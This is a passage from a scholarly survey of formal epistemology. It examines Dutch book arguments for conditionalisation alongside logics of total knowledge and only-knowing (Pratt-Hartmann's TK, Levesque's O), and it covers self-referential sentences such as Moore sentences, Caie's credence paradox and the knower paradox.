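The bookmaker has no such book against an agent that conditions on TKp, even though this agent's noon credence in q differs from its morning credence in q given Kp. Suppose she sells it a £3 ticket on q in the morning for £2.40, conditional on Kp. If the barometer falls and the friend doesn't call, the agent will sell the ticket back for £2 and lose 40p. If the barometer falls and the friend does call, the ticket is certain to pay £3, and the agent gains 60p. The bookmaker can't tell from Kp alone whether the agent will price the ticket at £2 or £3 at noon. By the agent's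 morning credences, the possible loss and gain balance, since 0.3 × 40p = 0.2 × 60p.

### Why the statements exclude one another

No two of the four statements of total knowledge in this example can be true together. Although p and p ∧ q can both be true, TKp and TK(p ∧ q) cannot, because TKp implies that the agent does not know q and TK(p ∧ q) implies that it does.

Pratt-Hartmann derives the general result from Theorem 4. Suppose that TKφ and TKψ could both be true of the same agent. TKψ implies Kψ, so TKφ can't imply ¬Kψ, and by Theorem 4 it must imply Kψ. Now suppose that Kφ implied some objective sentence χ that Kψ did not. By the definition of TK, an agent whose total knowledge was φ would know χ, but an agent whose total knowledge was ψ would not. TKφ and TKψ could then not both be true of the same agent, which contradicts the first supposition. The same argument works with φ and ψ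 exchanged. Kφ and Kψ therefore imply the same objective sentences, so TKφ and TKψ are equivalent.

As a result, any two statements of total knowledge that are not equivalent exclude each other, whatever the agent's evidence. If we count equivalent statements as one, and the agent is certain that one of them will be true, they form a partition, as Lewis's Dutch book and the converse theorem require. TKψ can then take the place that T(E) had in auto-epistemic conditionalisation. T(E) concerns what the agent learns in one episode, whereas TKψ covers everything it knows by the end of that episode. For example, if an agent's total knowledge is B, and it then learns E and forgets nothing, its total knowledge becomes B ∧ E.

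TKψ specifies what the agent knows, but the bookmaker can derive a price from it only by assuming A1, that knowledge determines credence. In the logic of Belle and colleagues, which combines total knowledge with degrees of belief, "all that is known is p or q" does not imply any particular degree of belief in p, or even that the degree is above zero. Two agents who know only that p or q is true can have different credences in p if they started with different priors.

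### Agents that go on learning

Because most agents update more than once, Pratt-Hartmann attaches a time to each operator, so that K₁ and TK₁ might refer to noon and K₂ and TK₂ to one o'clock. He assumes that time moves in discrete steps and that the agent never forgets. A worlds-based model for this language divides the worlds separately for each time, and the division becomes finer as the agent learns more.

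Suppose that at noon a reliable neighbour promises to find out about the coast and tell the agent by one o'clock. The agent then knows that it will know by one o'clock whether it is raining there (K₂q ∨ K₂¬q). This sentence is about the agent's knowledge, but at noon it describes a future event, much as a weather forecast does. The definition of TK₁ therefore treats sentences about later knowledge as if they were objective. It leaves out sentences about knowledge at earlier times because the agent is already certain whether they are true, so conditioning on them would change nothing.

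Both theorems carry over. First, for every sentence about the world and the agent's knowledge from noon onwards, TK₁φ settles whether the agent knows that sentence at noon. Second, the agent's total knowledge at noon is always equivalent to total knowledge of some sentence about the world and the agent's *later* knowledge. So the neighbour's promise can be an essential part of what the agent knows at noon, but a remark about the agent's present ignorance cannot.

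The definition of TK at each time refers to the operators for later times, so it has to start at the last moment when the agent knows anything and work backwards. Pratt-Hartmann considers a finite lifespan a reasonable assumption for both natural and artificial agents, and he leaves open whether a similar language could be made for an agent that goes on learning forever.

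## Where a statement of total knowledge is impossible or ambiguous

If TKψ is true of an agent, it determines everything the agent knows. But A2 also requires that some such sentence be true of the agent when the bookmaker makes her later offer. That fails if no sentence can express everything the agent knows. And if we replace TK with an older operator for "all I know", a true statement of total knowledge may be true of two agents who know different things. The damage to the Dutch book varies a good deal from case to case.

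### Sentences that can't be all one knows

Let p again be the proposition that the barometer has fallen, and q that it is raining at the coast. An agent can know the sentence "I know p or I know q". If it has read the fallen barometer, it knows p, and by introspection it knows that it knows p or knows q. But no agent can know this sentence and nothing more. Suppose TK(Kp ∨ Kq) were true.

1. What the agent knows is true, so it knows p or it knows q.
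2. Knowing Kp ∨ Kq does not imply p, since an agent that knows only q also knows Kp ∨ Kq, and the barometer may not have fallen. By the definition of TK, our agent does not know p.
3. The same reasoning with p and q exchanged shows that it does not know q.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict line 1.

In *Towards a Theory of Knowledge and Ignorance* (1985), Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses call a sentence honest if an agent could truthfully claim that it is all the agent knows, and dishonest otherwise. We can test a sentence by pooling the worlds from every knowledge state in which an agent would know it. The sentence is honest if an agent that considers exactly the pooled worlds possible still knows it. For "I know p or I know q", the pool contains the three worlds where at least one of p and q is true. An agent that considers just these worlds possible knows neither p nor q, so the sentence is dishonest.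 The sentence "p or q" has the same pool but is honest, because the agent does know that p or q is true.

In a propositional language, TKφ can be true exactly when φ passes this test. An agent whose total knowledge is φ can know only the objective sentences that Kφ implies, namely those true throughout the pool. However, Halpern and Moses's theory doesn't supply what A2 requires. Belle and colleagues point out that "all I know" is a meta-linguistic notion in that theory, something a theorist says about the agent. The Dutch book requires a sentence in the agent's own language, because the agent has to quote a price for it in the morning.

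Impossible sentences do the book little harm. With two propositions, Kp ∨ Kq is true in five of the fifteen knowledge states, and each of the five has a statement of its own: TKp, TKq, TK(p ∧ q), TK(p ∧ ¬q) or TK(¬p ∧ q). The bookmaker can use whichever is true. TK(Kp ∨ Kq) has credence zero, so any bet conditional on it lapses. The practical risk is that a program might store "I know p or I know q" as its record of everything it has learned. If it then tried to conditionalise on having that total knowledge, it would have to divide by zero. (A similar sentence about the future is unproblematic. At noon, all an agent knows may be that by one o'clock it will know p or know q.)

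### Levesque's operator

Hector Levesque introduced an operator for "all I know" in 1990, ten years before TK. Halpern and Lakemeyer explain his operator, O, as a combination of two claims, that the agent knows at least φ and that it knows at most φ. In terms of worlds:

Oφ is true in W if and only if W contains exactly the worlds where φ is true.

If φ mentions the agent's knowledge, whether φ is true in a world also depends on W. Levesque keeps W fixed even when he evaluates φ in worlds the agent has ruled out. He also allows the actual world to lie outside W, so the agent can be wrong, and K is closer to belief than to knowledge.

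Pratt-Hartmann proves that O and TK agree for objective φ. If the language has infinitely many propositions, we have to exclude any set W to which another world could be added without changing what the agent believes. O and TK can differ when φ is about the agent's knowledge. For example, φ could be "if I do not know p, then q", or ¬Kp → q. Suppose that O(¬Kp → q) is true in W.

- If the agent knows p, the conditional is true in every world, because its "if" part is false. W must then contain every world, but an agent in that state does not know p, so this case is impossible.
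- If the agent does not know p, the conditional is true in exactly the worlds where q is true. W must then be the set of q-worlds. An agent in that state indeed does not know p, so this case is possible.

An agent that knows only this conditional therefore knows q. Levesque wanted this result because it captures default reasoning, in which an agent draws a conclusion because it knows of nothing to the contrary. In Halpern and Lakemeyer's example, an agent knows only that Tweety is a bird and that birds typically fly, and it concludes that Tweety flies. We can write the default as "if Tweety is a bird and I do not know that Tweety can't fly, then Tweety flies". If the agent learns that Tweety can't fly, the default no longer applies and the agent drops its conclusion.

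### One sentence, two states

Unlike the statement in the Tweety example, O(Kp → p) does not determine what the agent knows, because two different states make it true. Here Kp → p means "if I know p, then p". In the first state, the agent has ruled out no worlds. It does not know p, so the conditional is true in every world, and the state contains exactly those worlds. In the second, the agent has ruled out exactly the worlds where p is false. It knows p, so the conditional is true only where p is true, and the state again contains exactly those worlds. No other state qualifies, because the agent either knows p or doesn't, and each case determines the worlds where the conditional is true.

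Liu and Belle (2026), in *Epistemic Modal Logic Meets Algebraic Model Counting*, note that only one state can satisfy Oφ if φ is objective, but there may be several otherwise. Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic, a theory of how agents reason from premises about their own beliefs, gives the same two answers. Moore's agent starts from its premises and adds "I believe χ" for everything it believes and "I do not believe χ" for everything else. If what follows is exactly the set of beliefs it assumed, the set is a stable expansion of the premises. Levesque showed, as *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) recounts, that the beliefs of an agent that only knows α form a stable expansion of α. Suppose the premise is Kp → p. If the agent assumes that it believes p, then p follows, so the assumption is correct. If it assumes that it does not believe p, then p does not follow, so that assumption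 is also correct.

*Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) also shows that a stable expansion need not be minimal, using a set of premises with two expansions, one with a belief in p and one without. *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* (2011) describes Moore's logic as assuming that the premises represent all the agent knows, so that its beliefs are grounded in them. The larger expansion is suspicious by this standard, because the premises support p only with the help of the agent's belief in p.

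A bookmaker who is told only that O(Kp → p) is true cannot price a ticket on p. Suppose the agent is certain in the morning that O(Kp → p) will be true of it at noon, and has credence 1/2 in each of the two states. It trusts itself to believe p only if p is true, and it thinks that p is as likely as not if it ends up with no belief either way. Its morning credence in p is therefore

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

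The agent's credence in p is 3/4 in the morning and will be either 1 or 1/2 at noon. Lewis's book should exploit such a difference, so the bookmaker sells the agent a £1 ticket on p for 75p in the morning. If the agent has no belief about p at noon, the bookmaker can buy the ticket back for 50p, and the agent loses 25p. If the agent believes p, it will not sell for less than £1, and it gains 25p. The bookmaker has no sure profit, so the argument gives the agent no reason to keep its credence at 3/4.

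The bookmaker would do better to use the objective statements Op and O⊤ (where ⊤ is any logical truth), which distinguish the two states. The agent just described is also safe from books that use these statements, since its noon credences match its morning credences given each one. But suppose its credence in p, given that it comes to believe p, is only 1/2. In the morning the bookmaker buys a £1 ticket on p from the agent for 50p, conditional on Op. She also sells it, for 20p, a ticket that pays 40p if Op is true. If the agent believes p at noon, she sells it a £1 ticket on p for £1. It loses 50p on the two bets on p and makes 20p on the other ticket, for a net loss of 30p. If it does not believe p, it loses the 20p it paid for the ticket on Op. An agent that plans to become certain of p on no evidence is therefore open to a Dutch book.

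### What TK gives up

TK has no such double solutions, because it depends on φ only through Kφ. If knowing one sentence is equivalent to knowing another, then TK of the first is equivalent to TK of the second. Every agent knows "if I know p, then p", since an agent that knows p has ruled out all the worlds where p is false. Knowing this conditional therefore adds nothing, so TK(Kp → p) is equivalent to TK⊤. TK(Kp → p) is false of the agent that believes p, because that agent knows something that the conditional does not imply. O(Kp → p) is true of that agent because O also evaluates the conditional in worlds that the agent has ruled out.

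The two operators give quite different results for sentences about the agent's own knowledge. The table shows which worlds the agent can't rule out when each sentence is all it knows.

| Sentence φ | Worlds if TKφ is true | Worlds if Oφ is true |
|---|---|---|
| p | those where p is true | those where p is true |
| Kp | those where p is true | impossible |
| Kp ∨ Kq | impossible | impossible |
| ¬Kp → q | impossible | those where q is true |
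| ¬Kp → p | those where p is true | impossible |
| Kp → p | all | all, or those where p is true |

The fourth row shows why TK cannot support default reasoning. An agent knows "if I do not know p, then q" exactly when it knows "I know p or I know q", which we have seen cannot be anyone's total knowledge. Pratt-Hartmann adds that this disjunction is symmetric in p and q, so it gives no reason to draw a conclusion about q rather than one about p. But under O, ¬Kp → q leads to q and ¬Kq → p leads to p, even though an agent that knows either conditional also knows the other. He concludes that any notion of total knowledge that ignores this difference is unlikely to be useful for defaults of Levesque's kind.

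A conditionaliser doesn't need such defaults. If all it knows is that Tweety is a bird, its credence that Tweety flies equals its prior credence that Tweety flies given that this is all it knows. Its new credence can be high without being 1, and can fall when the agent learns more.

O settles an agent's knowledge, even for objective sentences, only if the model includes enough worlds. Halpern and Lakemeyer stress that Levesque always counts every assignment of truth values as a conceivable world. Molick and Belle (2026), in *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing*, allow models that contain only some of these worlds. They use O to define an operator for abduction, the kind of inference a doctor makes from symptoms to a diagnosis. One of their models has a single world, where the patient has both flu and a fever. O(flu) is true in that model, yet the agent also knows about the fever, which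 flu does not logically imply. In Levesque's semantics, an agent that knew only about the flu would not know about the fever. A bookmaker therefore can't price a ticket on the fever from O(flu) unless she also knows which worlds the model leaves out.

### Adding probabilities to O

Logics that combine O with probabilities have avoided double solutions by allowing only objective sentences inside O. In the logic of Belle and colleagues, which Liu and Belle also use, O(A: 0.8) means that all the agent believes is that A has probability 0.8. The agent's state is the set of all probability distributions that assign A this value. Some of them assign an unrelated proposition B a probability of 0.1 and others 0.9. The agent therefore has no particular credence in B, and so no fair price at which a bookmaker could trade tickets on B with it.

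The statement gives the agent a price for every ticket only if it determines a single distribution. Liu and Belle ensure that it does by adding that the basic propositions are independent. If A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.6, then "A and B" has probability 0.48, and every other combination of A and B has a definite probability. The bookmaker can then work out the agent's prices from the statement without using A1 to get from knowledge to credence.

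Belle and colleagues also show how evidence changes such a state. An agent has credence 0.6 that a solution is acidic, and dips litmus paper into it. The result is twice as likely if the solution is acidic as if it is not. Multiplying 0.6 by 2 and 0.4 by 1 gives weights of 1.2 and 0.4, so the new credence is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, as conditionalisation requires. Belle and colleagues leave open what form Levesque's defaults would take in a logic with probabilities.

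### Agents that know infinitely many things

Some agents have knowledge that no TK sentence describes. In the previous section, the agent that knew of every odd-numbered lamp that it was on, and of no even-numbered one, was an example. Pratt-Hartmann's Theorem 2 shows that a single consistent sentence, which does not itself contain TK, can describe an agent of this kind. Suppose that wires run from some lamps to others. Half of the sentence makes the following claims:

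- The agent knows of some lamp with no incoming wire that it is on.
- From every lamp that the agent knows to be on, a wire runs to a lamp that it knows to be on.
- No lamp that the agent knows to be on has more than one incoming wire.

Suppose we follow the wires from the lamp with no incoming wire, always moving to a lamp that the agent knows to be on. The path can't return to the first lamp, which has no incoming wire, or to a later one, which would then have two incoming wires. The path therefore reaches infinitely many lamps, so the agent knows infinitely many lamps to be on. By a similar argument, the other half of the sentence implies that there are also infinitely many lamps that the agent does not know to be on.

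A sentence ψ names only finitely many lamps. As with the odd-numbered lamps, an agent whose total knowledge was ψ would either know of every unnamed lamp that it is on or know this of none of them. The set of lamps it knew to be on would therefore be finite or cofinite (containing all but finitely many lamps). The set that this agent knows to be on is neither, so no ψ can express its total knowledge.

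In a purely propositional language, any consistent sentence about what the agent knows is compatible with some statement of total knowledge, provided the sentence doesn't contain TK. An agent might still know infinitely many separate facts, but no single sentence would imply that it did.

A program might know of every number whether it is even. If its language has a name for each number and treats "even" as an ordinary predicate, it knows infinitely many numbers to be even and infinitely many not to be. No TK sentence is then true of it, whatever else it has learned. An agent that starts with finitely many facts and adds one at a time never reaches such a state. The program's designer could make arithmetic part of the logic, as Pratt-Hartmann does with identity. But numbers are no longer interchangeable once "even" has a fixed meaning, so his proof that TK settles all of an agent's knowledge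 would not apply as it stands.

If an agent might end up in a state that no TK sentence describes, the TK sentences are still mutually exclusive but no longer cover every case, so they do not form a partition. Lewis's Dutch book still works against an agent that plans to make a mistake when some TKψ is true, provided that TKψ has positive credence. If TKψ is false, the agent loses the price of its side bet, whatever state it is in. But the converse theorem no longer guarantees that a conditionaliser is safe, because an agent might conditionalise correctly on every TKψ and still lose money through its plans for a state that none of them describes.

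The bookmaker can exploit those plans if some other sentence picks out the state. If the agent is certain that only one undescribed state is possible, and Theorem 2's sentence is true in that state, the bookmaker can use that sentence much as she used K¬b in the Monty Hall problem. But if infinitely many such states are possible, every sentence she tries may fit several states in which the agent has different prices. She may then be able to make a profit very likely but not guarantee it.

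### Time without a last moment

Pratt-Hartmann defines the total-knowledge operator TK for each time in terms of the operators for later times, starting from a last moment. The assumption that the agent never forgets keeps these definitions from being circular. A forgetful agent could be unsure at time 2 what it had known at time 1, so its total knowledge at time 2 would have to cover facts about time 1. TK₂ would then depend on TK₁, which already depends on TK₂.

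Without a last moment, the definition never reaches a starting point. Pratt-Hartmann also doubts whether the operators would make sense, and gives this endless series as his reason:

TK₁(¬TK₂⊤), TK₂(¬TK₃⊤), TK₃(¬TK₄⊤), …

TK₂⊤ means that at time 2 the agent knows only logical truths. According to the first sentence in the series, all the agent knows at time 1 is that it will know something beyond logical truths at time 2. At time 2, all it knows is that it will know something beyond logical truths at time 3, and so on forever.

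A series that stops is not puzzling. If time 3 is the last moment, the agent might then learn that the barometer has fallen, so that TK₃p is true. TK₂(¬TK₃⊤) and TK₁(¬TK₂⊤) can also be true, because the agent's expectation of learning something eventually leads to a fact about the barometer. In the endless series, that expectation never leads to a fact about the outside world. Pratt-Hartmann finds this disquieting but not obviously contradictory, and he leaves open whether all the sentences could be true together.

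A bookmaker can't sell tickets on TK₁ sentences unless something determines whether they pay. Since any Dutch book contains finitely many bets, she might choose a language that can't describe times long after the last bet. But that also limits what the agent can say it knows. Suppose the language can't describe anything after two o'clock, and at noon a neighbour promises to tell the agent by three whether it is raining at the coast. If the language can't describe the promise without mentioning three o'clock, TK₁p may be true whether or not the neighbour has made it. If the neighbour makes such promises mainly in bad weather, the promise should raise the agent's credence in rain. A1 then fails, because two agents can know the same sentences of the restricted language and have different credences.

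Several more recent logics describe change in a way that doesn't require a last moment. Belle and Lakemeyer (2017), in *Reasoning About Probabilities in Unbounded First-Order Dynamical Domains*, use an only-believing operator for agents whose beliefs change through noisy actions. The logics of *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) and of Liu and Belle include an operator meaning "after any sequence of actions", where the sequence can be of any length. Liu and Belle state the agent's total beliefs once, at the start, along with the laws by which actions change the world, and what the agent believes after any given sequence of actions follows from these.

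In the starting statements they consider, those laws do not mention beliefs, so the agent cannot start out knowing only that it will know more later, and Pratt-Hartmann's series does not arise. Their method of calculation also leaves out sensing, so it does not cover an agent that updates on what it observes. *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2025) does allow noisy sensing, in programs for robots that decide what to do by checking their own beliefs.

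## Propositions that depend on what the agent believes about them

A ticket on rain pays out according to the weather, whatever the agent believes. But an agent that can describe its own beliefs can also trade tickets on propositions whose truth may depend on whether it learns them or what credence it has in them. Some of these propositions expose the agent to a Dutch book only if it conditionalises on the wrong proposition, while others do so whatever credence it has in them.

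### Facts the agent expects to miss

Van Fraassen discussed a mild case in 1980, "my partner is cheating me and I will never know", which Willer (2010), in *New Surprises for the Ramsey Test*, credits to Richmond Thomason. Suppose a shopkeeper has credence 0.1 that his business partner is cheating him, and credence 0.9 that he will never know, given that his partner is cheating. He therefore has credence 0.09 that his partner is cheating and he will never know, and credence 0.01 that his partner is cheating and he will find out.

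One day he learns that his partner is cheating him. If he conditionalises on the cheating alone, he becomes certain of it, but his credence that he will never know about it becomes 0.09/0.10 = 0.9. If he conditionalises on having learned of the cheating, as auto-epistemic conditionalisation requires, he rules out the case where his partner cheats him and he never knows, which had credence 0.09. His credence that he will never know then becomes 0.

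A bookmaker can exploit the first plan. Beforehand, she sells the shopkeeper a ticket for 50p that pays £50 if he learns that his partner is cheating. If he does learn this, she sells him a £100 ticket on "I will never know" for £90, which is his fair price although the ticket is already worthless. He loses £40.50 overall. If he never learns of any cheating, he loses the 50p.

There is nothing wrong with the shopkeeper's conditional credence of 0.9. Frank Ramsey described people who argue about "if p, then q" as "fixing their degrees of belief in q given p". On the supposition that the partner is a cheat, the shopkeeper probably won't find out. Willer uses examples like this to argue that supposing something differs from entering the state one would be in if one believed it. When someone who accepts "if Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it" supposes that she is deceiving him, he concludes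 that he does not believe she is. If the supposition put him in a genuine state of belief, he would also conclude, by introspection, that he does believe it, and his supposition would be inconsistent, which it plainly isn't.

Willer also concludes that *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer q from p and "if p, then q", is to blame, but this second conclusion is easier to resist. It is absurd to believe "Sally is deceiving me and I do not believe it", so Willer holds that a rational agent must accept its negation. Combined with the conditional "if Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it", that negation seems to prove that Sally is honest, merely because she is clever enough to hide a deception. But an agent with credences can refuse to accept the negation instead of giving up *modus ponens*. The shopkeeper could never become certain that "he is cheating me and I will never know" is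 true, but his credence in it is 0.09, so he has no reason to be certain that it is false.

### True until the agent learns it

Suppose the agent's friend at the coast calls at noon and says, "It's raining here, and you don't know it." Her remark is true when she makes it, but the second half becomes false when the agent learns from her that it's raining. Philosophers call sentences of this form Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore.

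Let q be the proposition that it is raining at the coast, and let K₁ refer to what the agent knows at noon, once any call is over. The agent can't know q ∧ ¬K₁q at noon, because knowing it would require knowing q, which would make ¬K₁q false. The proposition that the agent has learned this conjunction at noon therefore has credence zero, so the usual formula doesn't apply to it. If the agent conditionalised on the conjunction itself, it would become certain both that q is true and that it doesn't know q at noon.

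The agent can still have a sensible price for a ticket on q ∧ ¬K₁q. In the earlier example of the friend, the agent's morning credence in rain without a successful call was 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. If the friend calls at noon, the agent's credence in the Moore sentence falls to 0. If she does not, the agent knows that it does not know q, so its credence in the Moore sentence equals its credence in q, which is 2/3 if the barometer has fallen and 1/9 if it has not. Weighted by their morning probabilities, these credences average 0.25, so the bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit. An agent could even have credence 0.99 in a Moore sentence about the present, if it was not quite certain of the rain.

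To learn what the friend has told it, the agent needs to specify the time to which the claim about its knowledge refers. If K₀ refers to what the agent knew just before the call, the friend's remark becomes q ∧ ¬K₀q, which stays true after the agent hears it. The agent was already certain of ¬K₀q, so the remark adds only q to its knowledge. The agent can never know q ∧ ¬K₁q at noon, but at one o'clock it may learn that it was raining at noon and that it did not know this at the time.

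### Conditionals that shift with the evidence

Other sentences may need a date even though they don't mention knowledge. McNamara and Zhang's *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating* discusses a fair die that has landed out of sight. Most people would have credence 1/2 in "it landed even" and 1/3 in "if it landed low (on 1, 2 or 3), it landed on 2". After learning only that the die landed even, their credence in the conditional would be 1, since 2 is the only low even number. Yet conditionalisation allows a credence of at most (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts.

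It seems a bookmaker can exploit the difference. Each trade below is at least fair by the agent's credences at the time.

| Agent's trade | Even, conditional true | Even, conditional false | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a $25 ticket on "even" for $11 | +$14 | +$14 | −$11 |
| Sells a $30 ticket on "even, and if low, then 2" for $10 | −$20 | +$10 | +$10 |
| After learning "even", buys a $30 ticket on "if low, then 2" for $25 | +$5 | −$25 | no sale |
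| Total | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

McNamara and Zhang reply that the agent may be certain from the start that if the die landed even, then if it landed low, it landed on 2. Such an agent is certain that it will win the third bet if the bookmaker offers it, so by its own reckoning the middle column should show a gain of $5 on that bet and $29 in total. McNamara and Zhang propose a rule called conditional conditionalisation, on which the agent's credence in B after learning A equals its earlier credence in "if A, then B", given A. They prove that if an agent evaluates betting plans in this way and is safe from books at a single time, it is safe from diachronic books exactly when it follows their rule. On most theories of conditionals, the rule agrees with ordinary conditionalisation for sentences that contain no conditionals.

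However, the agent makes $29 only if the conditional counts as false for the second ticket and true for the third. A bookmaker who wrote the same payment rule on both tickets would still make her dollar. The two tickets could reasonably pay out differently if "if low, then 2" expresses one proposition before the agent learns that the die landed even and another afterwards. Contextualists about conditionals hold a view of this kind, which McNamara and Zhang mention but do not rely on. On that view, the agent has sold a ticket on one proposition and bought one on another, so the agent has not sold a bet and bought it back at a loss. As with Moore sentences, the remedy is for each ticket to specify the information to which the conditional is relative. But the agent's beliefs do not affect how the die landed, so this case is milder than the ones that follow.

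### A sentence about its own credence

In 2013 Michael Caie drew attention to sentences that remain problematic even when a date is added. Let π be the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2". Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, describes a formal version and notes that a rational agent will plausibly be certain that π is true if and only if the agent's credence in π is below 1/2. This equivalence only spells out what π means.

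Suppose that the agent also knows its own credences.

- If its credence in π is below 1/2, it knows this and so is certain that π is true. By the probability axioms, its credence in π should then be 1.
- If its credence in π is 1/2 or more, it knows this and so is certain that π is false. Its credence in π should then be 0.

Both cases end in contradiction, so an agent that knows its own credences cannot satisfy the probability axioms here.

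*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) gives an everyday example, adapted from one by Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and Alice is no good at acting. She will therefore get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. Alice's credence is about an ordinary event, but she is in the same position as an agent considering π.

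Slightly imperfect self-knowledge would remove the contradiction. Campbell-Moore cites a result by Paul Christiano and colleagues that the probability axioms are compatible with an approximate form of introspection that applies only to open intervals. For example, an agent might have credence 1/2 in π and be certain that this credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but be unsure whether it is below 1/2. A later section discusses whether the Dutch book argument requires agents to know their credences exactly.

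A proposition can depend on the agent's credence in it without leading to contradiction. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, adapted from Jennifer Carr, a reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand exactly if your credence that you will is at least 1/2. If your credence is 1 you will succeed, and if it is 0 you will fail, so either credence is correct. A bookmaker can exploit any credence in between. For example, someone with credence 0.6 will succeed, but will sell a £1 ticket on success for 60p and so lose 40p. Avoiding a sure loss therefore requires being certain of success or certain of failure, but does not favour either.

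### When the price decides the bet

Whatever credence the agent has in π, a bookmaker can make the agent lose money. The bookmaker asks for the agent's price for a ticket that pays £1 if π is true, works out from that price whether π is true, and then buys the ticket from the agent if π is true or sells it to the agent if π is false.

| Credence in π | π is | Bookmaker | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
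| 0 | true | takes the ticket for nothing | £1.00 |
| 0.4 | true | buys the ticket for 40p | £0.60 |
| 0.5 | false | sells the ticket for 50p | £0.50 |
| 0.6 | false | sells the ticket for 60p | £0.60 |
| 1 | false | sells the ticket for £1 | £1.00 |

The bookie needs no private information, because the agent also knows its own credence. Campbell-Moore proves that the same is true of any "undermining" sentence, meaning one that would be false if the agent were certain of it and true if the agent were certain of its negation.

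The converse theorem, which is supposed to guarantee that conditionalisers are safe from Dutch books, also fails for sentences like these. Suppose Alice will learn at noon whether her boss follows his strange rule. In the morning she has credence 1/2 that he does, and credence 0.7 that she will be promoted if he does. She plans to conditionalise. The bookmaker sells her a ticket for 20p that pays 40p if the boss follows the rule. If Alice learns that he does, her credence in promotion becomes 0.7, which is too high for her to be promoted. The bookmaker then sells her a £1 ticket on promotion for 70p. She loses 70p on that ticket and makes 20p on the first, for a net loss of 50p. If the boss does not follow the rule, she loses the 20p she paid for the first ticket.

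The usual defence of conditionalisers, that the noon ticket is worth 70p by Alice's morning credences and so buying it costs her nothing on average, relies on credences that ignore the effect of her own plan. Under the boss's rule, a planned credence of 0.7 rules out promotion, so if she took her plan into account, her morning credence in promotion given the rule should be 0. If she then changed her planned credence to 0, promotion would be certain under the rule, and her conditional credence should be 1. In general, her conditional credence should be 1 if her planned credence is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. No planned credence equals the conditional credence she should have if she plans it, so Alice can't conditionalise if she foresees her own response.

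Caie responds by comparing credences by the losses they would bring about. An agent facing one £1 bet on π and another on its negation does best overall with credence 1/2 in π and credence 1 in "not π". π is then false, so the agent can lose 50p on the first bet and nothing on the second. An agent with credence 1/2 in both propositions can lose 50p on each bet. Caie reaches the same credences by asking which would be most accurate if the agent adopted them, measuring inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth. He concludes that rationality may require an agent to violate the probability axioms.

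Campbell-Moore raises several problems for this proposal. Caie's agent would pay £1.50 for two tickets, one on π and one on "not π", that together are certain to pay £1. An agent that obeys the axioms would break even on the pair. No credences minimise the loss on each single bet and also on the pair, so the recommendation depends on which bets we count. Caie's way of assessing accuracy has stranger results. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if the agent's credence in it lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2. If negative credences are possible, the most accurate credence is −1/4, because the sentence is then false and no other credence comes as close to its truth value.

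The proposal gives up the probability axioms to preserve introspection, but its new standard also conflicts with introspection. For the sentence "my credence in this sentence is at most 1/2", the most accurate credence is exactly 1/2, which makes the sentence true. The agent is then only 50% confident of a true statement about its own credence.

Campbell-Moore replies that agents should not bet at their credences in such cases. Someone who knows that her credence in π is 0.6 also knows that π is false, so she would be foolish to pay anything for the ticket. If her credence were 0.4, she should be willing to pay up to £1. On this view, the bookmaker's profit shows only that the agent's credence differs from the fair price. She need not adopt the fair price as her new credence, because doing so would change whether π was true, and she would have to change her credence again.

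Anyone who defines credence as a fair price, as Pratt-Hartmann does, cannot give this reply. Campbell-Moore also notes that we can construct a similar sentence about prices: "my fair price for a £1 ticket on this sentence is below 50p". Separating credence from price doesn't settle what the agent should charge for that ticket.

Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about sentences like π. If that means quoting no price for the ticket on π, the bookmaker cannot trade it. The Dutch book argument assumes that the agent has a definite price for every proposition in its language, and π gives us a reason to make an exception.

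### Anti-experts

In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish between learning that your judgment is unreliable, meaning it doesn't track the truth well, and learning that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to be wrong. They argue that the two discoveries call for very different responses, and they prove limits on how far someone can reasonably consider themselves mistaken about a subject.

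Suppose a forecaster finds that her hunches about rain are wrong nine times out of ten. She can correct for this by forecasting the opposite of each hunch. But if her final forecasts are still wrong nine times out of ten after every correction she knows how to make, she is an anti-expert about rain. Reversing those forecasts would not help, because the reversed forecasts would then be her final forecasts.

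Suppose that Alice knows her credence in promotion, x, and obeys the probability axioms. Then she can't be more than 50% confident that her boss follows the rule, however good her evidence. If x is below 1/2, the rule implies that she will be promoted, so her credence in the rule can't exceed x. If x is 1/2 or more, the rule implies that she won't be promoted, so her credence in it can't exceed 1 − x. In both cases, the limit is at most 1/2. By the same reasoning, for any single proposition, she can't be more than 50% confident that her credence in it is on the wrong side of 1/2.

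Egan and Elga accept this kind of consequence. As Campbell-Moore explains, they hold that a rational agent should never come to believe that it is an anti-expert, so Alice has not really learned how her boss decides. This would protect her from the bookmaker's noon sale, which depended on her becoming certain of the rule. *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito, 2010) objects that believing oneself to be an anti-expert can make real people more rational. The derivation above does not rule this out, because it applies only to agents that know their own credences and obey the axioms. Campbell-Moore objects that the response does not extend to π. Alice can doubt a report about her boss, but in a language that can describe its own sentences, the equivalence for π may be a theorem of arithmetic, and an ideal agent is certain of such theorems.

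### The knower paradox

Sentences that refer to themselves cause trouble for knowledge as well as for credence. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the knower paradox in 1960. A simple version uses a sentence κ, "the agent does not know κ".

1. Suppose that the agent knows κ. What it knows is true, so it does not know κ, which is a contradiction.
2. The agent therefore does not know κ.
3. That is exactly what κ states, so κ is true.
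4. If the agent can follow this proof and knows that whatever it knows is true, it knows κ. This contradicts line 2.

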